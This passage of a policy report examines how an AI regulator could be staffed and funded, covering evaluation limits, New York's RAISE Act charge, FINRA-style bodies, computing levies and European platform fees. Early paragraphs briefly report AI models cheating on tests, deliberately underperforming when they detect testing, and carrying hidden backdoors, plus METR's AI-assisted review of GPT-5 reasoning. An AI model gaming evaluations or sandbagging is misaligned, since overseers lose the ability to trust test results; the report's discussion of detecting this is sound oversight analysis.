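More staff can run more tests, which reduces random error. If a model passes half of 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and running 400 tasks cuts it to about 5. But if the token limit was too low, or the tasks didn't resemble a real attack, the extra 300 tasks would have the same fault and wouldn't correct the result.

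The model can also distort a test by cheating (for example, finding the stored answers) or by deliberately doing badly if it detects that it is being tested. Hidden backdoors, which make a model behave differently when it receives a secret signal, are especially hard to find because testers can't try every possible input. The Institute for Progress calls testing for backdoors an open research problem that many more people could usefully work on. That supports hiring more researchers, but nobody can say how many it would take to solve the problem.

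Access to a company's evidence doesn't always lead to a firm conclusion. In the autumn of 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with extensive access to internal evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations remained very uncertain about how to combine it. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. A government inspector with a legal right to the documents would be sure of access, but might be no more certain about what they meant.

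Nguyen and colleagues suggest checking companies' processes and monitoring them continuously, instead of certifying a model after one set of tests. They also want any new body to state that its early results are provisional. Checking processes would make AI oversight more like bank supervision or the FAA's checks on factories, where staff numbers are a more useful guide. A regulator can tell whether a company followed its own security plan even if nobody can yet measure exactly how dangerous its model is.

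### Models that never reach the gate

The FDA has power over drug companies because they can't sell a new drug without its approval. AI Now Institute points out that AI has no equivalent approval requirement, and that it's unclear which companies belong to the AI industry. Walmart would count, for example, if the industry includes every company that develops an AI system for its own use.

Frontier models can escape a review before sale in three main ways.

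**Internal use.** Developers may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Thomas would require safety tests for these models too. If each developer had one important internal model for every one it released, the number of reviews would double. If each review took as many hours as the FDA's, a year with twelve released models would require 24 reviews, and the cost would rise from $32 million to $64 million.

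Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, anyone with suitable computers can copy and modify the model. Nobody can then recall every copy, whereas the FDA can order a drug off the market. In mid-2026 AISI found that a downloadable Chinese model, DeepSeek's V4-Pro, was about as good at hacking tasks as a closed model released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI cautioned that this didn't predict whether downloadable models would match the more recent jump in abilities. If they did match it as quickly, blocking a dangerous closed model would delay wide access to its abilities by only about five months.

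**Foreign developers.** US regulators can inspect foreign drug factories and stop shipments at the border, but a foreign AI model can enter the country over the internet. According to NIST, the US testing centre completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 after the Chinese company Z.ai released the model in June 2026. If a regulator reviewed eight substantial foreign models a year and spent as many hours on each review as the FDA does, its budget would rise by $21 million. It would still have no power to make the developers cooperate.

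Thomas proposes to regulate the American companies that supply foreign models to customers, since they have offices and assets in the United States. Cloud companies would be allowed to offer only approved models, and the government would keep a register of downloadable models it had tested at public expense. Determined individuals would still get around the rules, but Thomas argues that businesses account for most use. The proposal would therefore help more with everyday risks than with terrorism or crime, where one determined user may be enough to cause harm.

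The comparison with drugs is partly defensible because drug regulation covers more than the moment of sale. The FDA drug programme's $11.2 million per application includes work before and after the review, and at that rate regulating twelve AI models would cost $134 million. This is probably a fairer figure for a regulator that follows models from training to use, though it still doesn't include downloadable or foreign models.

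### Can AI tools replace some of the staff?

The older ratios come mostly from a time when people did all the reading. A single test of an AI model can now produce hundreds of pages of written reasoning for evaluators to read. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using AI to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. The review found many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. The NRC also reports that AI has shortened its licensing reviews.

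The time saved depends on how much of the job AI can do. If AI made half of a review three times as fast and left the rest unchanged, total hours would fall by a third, and a review of 7,849 hours would take about 5,200. Even if the first half took no time, the review would still need about 3,900 hours. A ratio based on older staffing could therefore be somewhat too high for document reviews, but it would be ten times too high only if AI took over most of the work.

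AI seems to help least with the work regulators most need. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are much stronger at coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The gap may close quickly, but for now a regulator can't count on AI to decide what to test or whether the evidence is good enough.

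A regulator also has to defend its decisions. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports concerns that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain. In 2024 the US Supreme Court stopped courts from deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous laws, which gives companies a better chance of overturning a decision. An official who blocked a model worth billions of dollars would need to explain the reasons in court, and citing an AI's recommendation would be a poor defence.

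The best tools will often come from the companies the regulator oversees. A model used to check another model from the same company may have the same blind spots. The regulator can reduce this risk by using several companies' models and having people check a sample of the results, though that reduces the savings.

Developers have the same tools. If they use AI to train more models and write longer safety reports, the regulator's workload could grow as fast as its productivity.

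## How could AI developers be charged for their own oversight?

An existing New York law will make the largest AI developers share the costs of the state office that supervises them, starting on 1 January 2027. Most proposals for a national regulator would also charge the industry, but they differ on which companies should pay, how to divide the costs and how to stop the payers from influencing the regulator.

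### New York's charge

The charge is part of the RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for frontier developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026). Only "large frontier developers" pay the charge. These are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

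Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the state's Department of Financial Services will charge these developers "pro rata shares" of the operating expenses of administering the law, including indirect costs. The department houses the new office.

"Pro rata" means in proportion, but the law doesn't specify in proportion to what. The basis could be revenue, computing power or the number of models, or each company could pay an equal share. The department's other charges don't show which basis applies, because it bills insurers according to the premiums they collect in New York but can divide the cost of bank supervision in whatever proportions it considers fair.

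A large developer can't legally develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share. That ban is a much stronger threat than the fine for not filing, which is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. If a company pays late, the office can also charge it an additional amount equal to what it owes.

The office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), received $10.4 million for the fiscal year ending in March 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *SFY 2026 27 adopted budget report*. The governor had proposed $21.2 million. Legislators cut this by about half even though developers will repay at least part of the money, so charging the industry has not protected DIGIT's budget, just as it hasn't protected the SEC's.

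If six developers split the whole $10.4 million equally, each would pay $1.7 million. The first bills will probably be smaller, because the law covers only the last three months of the fiscal year and DIGIT has other work. Asrow (2026) described DIGIT in *Joint Legislative Public Hearing on FY 2027 Executive Budget* as a body for "digital safety and technological governance" in general. By early December, the department did not seem to have announced a first assessment or a formula for dividing it.

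DIGIT has had little time to prepare. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). The law is unclear on whether developers will pay for that unit too.

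Some companies will cause work for DIGIT without paying for it. A developer with a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue still has to report critical safety incidents, and the larger companies will cover the cost of reading those reports. Companies that only use or host other developers' models are not charged either.

Two developments could change what developers pay. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the law a possible prime target of the federal government's campaign against state AI rules, and if a court struck it down, the charge would end. A proposed second RAISE Act would expand the office's work by adding state-licensed independent audits and closer scrutiny of how companies develop models, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight, according to safety expert* (2026). Developers would then share a larger total cost.

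### Dividing $100 million among six developers

The choice of formula matters more for a national regulator with a larger budget. In the example below, six developers share a bill of $100 million. Developers A and B have roughly the annual revenue that Anthropic and OpenAI reached in the third quarter of 2026. The other revenue figures, and all the shares of computing use, are invented.

| Developer | AI revenue | Share of computing use | Equal shares | By revenue | By computing use |
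|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $68 billion | 25% | $16.7 million | $48.6 million | $25 million |
| B | $40 billion | 25% | $16.7 million | $28.6 million | $25 million |
| C | $20 billion | 30% | $16.7 million | $14.3 million | $30 million |
| D | $8 billion | 10% | $16.7 million | $5.7 million | $10 million |
| E | $3 billion | 8% | $16.7 million | $2.1 million | $8 million |
| F | $1 billion | 2% | $16.7 million | $0.7 million | $2 million |

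Equal shares are the simplest to calculate, and the NRC uses them for reactors, but AI developers differ from one another far more than reactors do. Developer F would pay 1.7 percent of its revenue and Developer A about 0.02 percent. A seventh company whose revenue had just passed $500 million would owe $14.3 million, nearly 3 percent of its revenue, while the other six would each save $2.4 million.

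Charging by revenue removes that jump, since the seventh company would owe less than $400,000. But it makes the regulator depend on two companies for 77 percent of its money, and it requires a definition of revenue. New York's $500 million threshold counts everything a developer and its affiliates earn. If DIGIT used the same measure to divide the bill, Google's parent, Alphabet, would pay about a hundred times as much as Anthropic on 2025 figures, mostly because of its advertising business. Counting only AI revenue would be fairer, but Google doesn't report it separately.

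Computing use is probably a better guide than revenue to which companies might build a dangerous model, and a fee based on it would also apply to a developer that spends heavily on research before it sells anything. In the example, C would pay the most even though its revenue is less than a third of A's. The regulator would have to decide whether to count only the computing used to train models or also the much more routine computing used to answer customers' questions. It would also need the power to inspect companies' records, because they treat these figures as trade secrets.

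### A FINRA for AI

In mid-2026 the design with the most prominent backers was a self-regulatory organization like FINRA, which charges brokers for their own oversight and is supervised by the SEC. Thomas proposed one for AI in April, and Google adopted the structure in a policy paper in June. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called in a July essay for an industry-funded body that the government would supervise, and he wanted it operating by the end of the year.

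Days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, in which the new regulator would report to the SEC. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. Under Google's version, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release so that the body could test them for dangerous abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first but later required to deploy a model in the United States. Nguyen and colleagues noted that the proposal left the financing largely undefined.

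The plan has made little visible progress since. The White House doesn't seem to have announced a decision on it, and its September agreement with AI companies relies on voluntary commitments and private auditors instead. The latest proposals in Congress would put a regulator in the Commerce Department, not under the SEC. With less than a month of 2026 left, the plan seems unlikely to meet Hassabis's target.

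An AI regulator modeled on FINRA would not need an annual appropriation, though its supervising agency would have to approve its budget. But FINRA has roughly 3,300 member firms, each supplying about 0.03 percent of its funding on average. If the AI regulator had six members, each would supply an average of 17 percent. FINRA therefore offers little evidence about whether a regulator can stay independent of a handful of funders.

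### A levy on computing

Thomas proposes collecting the money from companies that supply computing power, which would pay a percentage of computing spending and pass the cost on to their customers. The charge would cover foreign and freely downloadable models whenever they ran on American machines, even if their developers never dealt with the regulator. No single developer would supply a large part of the budget.

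The rate could be very low. Four large companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, mostly in data centres, which gives an idea of the scale of customers' spending on computing, though the two aren't the same. A levy of 15 cents per $1,000 on a base that large would raise about $100 million. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic was spending about $17.9 billion a year on computing and infrastructure. If its suppliers passed on the whole levy, Anthropic would pay $2.7 million, compared with the $48.6 million that a developer with its revenue would pay in the table.

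Film studios, weather forecasters and others that rent the same machines for work unrelated to frontier AI would pay the difference. Thomas accepts this because it spreads the cost. The trade is reasonable at 15 cents per $1,000, although it weakens the argument that companies should pay for the risks they create.

The levy would also need a rule for companies that supply their own computing. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so a charge only on sales of computing would not cover that training, while its competitors would pay. The levy would spread influence over the regulator less widely than it appears to, because Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. The companies paying it would still have a large interest in the regulator's decisions.

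### Fees for each model

A regulator could instead charge for every model it reviews, as the FDA does for drug applications. To raise $100 million a year from 12 major models, it would have to charge $8.3 million for each. With 36 releases a year, the fee would be $2.8 million, close to the $2.6 million a review would cost if it took as many hours as an FDA review and were billed at the NRC's hourly rate.

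Charging a fee for each new model is the fairest way to fund work that clearly concerns one model, but a poor way to fund everything else. The regulator's income would fall whenever companies released fewer models, and a start-up would pay as much for its first model as OpenAI would for its latest. Companies could also avoid the fee by calling a new model an update to an old one, or by keeping it for internal use.

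The FDA reduces the first of these problems by raising only about a fifth of its drug fees from applications and the rest from annual charges. With the same split, an AI regulator would collect $80 million in annual charges and $20 million in review fees, or $1.7 million in review fees for each of 12 models. Thomas proposes a narrower use of review fees, in which the government would pay for the first test of a downloadable model and the submitter would pay for a retest if it failed.

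### How Europe charges online platforms

The European Union and the UK already charge large technology companies for supervision, and both had to decide how to divide the cost among a few very different businesses.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU face the strictest duties and pay for their own supervision. The European Commission estimates the cost of supervising them and divides the total among them, mainly by number of users. A provider's fee can't exceed 0.05 percent of its worldwide annual profit. In 2023, the first year, the total was about €45 million.

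Under the profit cap, a company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and the Commission shifts its share to the others. Meta complained that this left profitable companies with a disproportionate part of the bill. The effect would be worse for AI, because OpenAI lost $21 billion in 2025, so it would have owed nothing the following year, and Anthropic was still making an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026. A regulator with the EU's cap could charge Google and Meta for its supervision of their two main competitors.

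Meta and TikTok challenged the fees in court, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees for 2023. The Commission had set out its method of counting users in those individual decisions. The court ruled that the method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have adopted it in a delegated act, a general rule that the European Parliament and the member states can block. The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months while the Commission corrected the procedure. The Commission called the correction purely formal and said it would adopt the necessary act.

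New York could run into similar trouble because its law also leaves the formula open. DIGIT can make rules, and defining "pro rata" in a rule before sending the first bills would be safer, since an AI company with several million dollars at stake can easily afford to challenge a formula it first sees on an invoice.

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, charges online services fees based on their revenue under the Online Safety Act, starting with the financial year 2026/27. A provider pays if its worldwide revenue from services the law covers is at least £250 million, unless its UK revenue is below £10 million. Ofcom estimated a rate of 0.02 to 0.03 percent. At that rate, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue of $108 billion a year would yield $22 million to $32 million, more than the US testing centre's 2026 funding but well below the $84 million that the Institute for Progress thinks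 the centre needs.

Ofcom's method suits AI better than the EU's because loss-making companies still pay. Ofcom needed a long consultation to define which revenue counts, and an AI regulator would face the same problem with Google's AI business. Ofcom also had to work on online safety for several years before it could charge platforms for it. It funded that work by keeping some of the money it collects for radio licences, and will recover the cost from platforms later. A new AI regulator would need a similar advance from taxpayers, because it would have to hire staff to calculate the fees before it could collect any.

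### When a few companies supply most of the money

The usual warning about industry funding comes from credit ratings. A company selling a bond pays an agency to rate how likely it is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. Nguyen and colleagues call this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

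The analogy with credit rating agencies is strong for private auditors but weaker for a public regulator. Bond issuers could switch agencies, so a strict agency risked losing customers. An AI developer that chooses its own auditor, as Illinois law will allow, can also switch to a more lenient one. But a developer that pays New York's assessment can't choose a different office to oversee it there.

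The Office of Thrift Supervision, a former federal agency funded by assessments on the savings banks it oversaw, is a closer comparison for a public regulator. Washington Mutual, the largest of those banks, supplied up to 15 percent of the agency's income between 2003 and 2008. Examiners repeatedly found weak lending at Washington Mutual, but the agency took little formal action before the bank failed in September 2008. In 2010 Congress passed a law abolishing the agency. In the example above, Developer A would supply 49 percent of the AI regulator's income if the formula used revenue.

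Dependence on fees can't fully explain what happened at Washington Mutual. The Federal Reserve was also slow to act on the problems it found at Silicon Valley Bank, and it didn't need that bank's money. But savings banks could switch regulators by changing their charters, which gave the thrift agency a financial reason to keep them happy.

A regulator's own decisions affect its income less if the law fixes the total to be collected rather than the rate. New York, the EU and Ofcom all start with the regulator's costs and divide them among the companies it regulates. Under that method, if the regulator blocked Developer A's main product and A's revenue fell by half, the other five developers would pay more the next year and the regulator would lose nothing. With a fixed percentage of revenue, the same decision would cut the regulator's income by 24 percent. A fixed fee for each model has a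 similar fault, because a regulator that discouraged releases would collect fewer fees.

Dividing a fixed total among the companies still leaves them some influence, because they can lobby for a smaller total, sue over the formula or delay payment. Six companies can also organize much more easily than thousands of brokers can.

### Proposed safeguards

The most common proposal is to give people from outside the industry a majority on the regulator's board. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from industry, and Thomas proposes that independent governors outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would jointly elect the industry governors instead of each having a seat. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

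The weak point in Thomas's plan is how it selects governors. Each candidate would need majority support from both the industry governors and the sitting independent ones. Thomas wants this so that companies respect the people who judge them, but it would also let the industry reject anyone it expects to be strict. The supervising agency could veto candidates but couldn't appoint its own. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that a public majority is enough in any case, because public governors can develop their own conflicts of interest and gradually shift the board's priorities.

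A second safeguard is a legal floor and ceiling on the regulator's budget. Thomas would set both as percentages of computing spending. For example, limits of 10 and 30 cents per $1,000 on a base of $650 billion would keep the budget between $65 million and $195 million. The floor would stop companies from underfunding the regulator, and the ceiling would protect them from unlimited bills. But because both limits would follow spending on data centres, the floor would drop in a slump even if the regulator had just as many models to test. A floor in dollars, adjusted for inflation, would avoid that.

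Nguyen and colleagues would separate funding by purpose. Only neutral, non-industry money would pay for deciding what counts as "safe" and "tested". AI companies would pay for testing tools that every evaluator could use. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would carry out the evaluations, for example by pairing the RAND Corporation's security experts with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

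This would protect the most important decisions, since a lenient standard affects every later test. It could also be expensive for whoever provides the neutral money. In the Institute for Progress's plan for the US testing centre, developing tests and standards accounts for $24.6 million of the $52 million in direct costs, or 47 percent. That figure includes building test software, which companies could fund under this scheme, so the neutral share would be smaller.

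They would also tie funding to access. Each company would sign a single agreement to provide money for several years and access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either. New York's law makes payment a condition of operating in the state but doesn't give DIGIT a right to test models.

### The case for general taxation

Taxpayer funding is the simplest way to stop AI companies from influencing a regulator through its budget. A budget of $100 million a year would cost each American about 29 cents. Everyone would benefit if oversight prevented a catastrophe, including people who never use AI. A tax-funded regulator could also study foreign models or small developers without having to decide who should pay, and companies would have no fee formula to challenge in court.

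Taxation is an especially good way to fund voluntary testing. The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart depend on companies choosing to share their models, and a fee would give those companies a reason to stop. The UK government already funds its institute from the science budget.

The main objection to taxpayer funding is that legislators often don't provide enough, as the American centre's small appropriation suggests. Another is that it's unfair for taxpayers to pay to supervise companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The evidence that more staff sped up the FDA's drug reviews, whoever paid them, weakens the argument that a regulator needs industry money to work well. But without industry money, the regulator still depends on Congress to fund the staff.

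Tax funding also makes a regulator more dependent on politicians. The president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, which is why Thomas prefers a private board with its own income. An administration that wanted to protect an AI company could replace the leaders of a tax-funded regulator and ask Congress to cut its budget. An industry-funded body would be harder to control like this, though the agency supervising it would still answer to the president and approve the body's budget.

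Governments can combine taxes and industry fees, as they do for nuclear power. Taxpayers cover about 16 percent of the NRC's budget, including some work that no single licensee should pay for. An AI regulator could use taxes for standards, research and foreign models, and charge developers for inspections and reviews of their own products. If taxpayers paid 47 percent of a $100 million budget, Developer A's revenue-based bill would fall from $48.6 million to about $26 million. But A's share of the industry's contribution would remain nearly half, so the regulator would still need a fixed total and a strong board.
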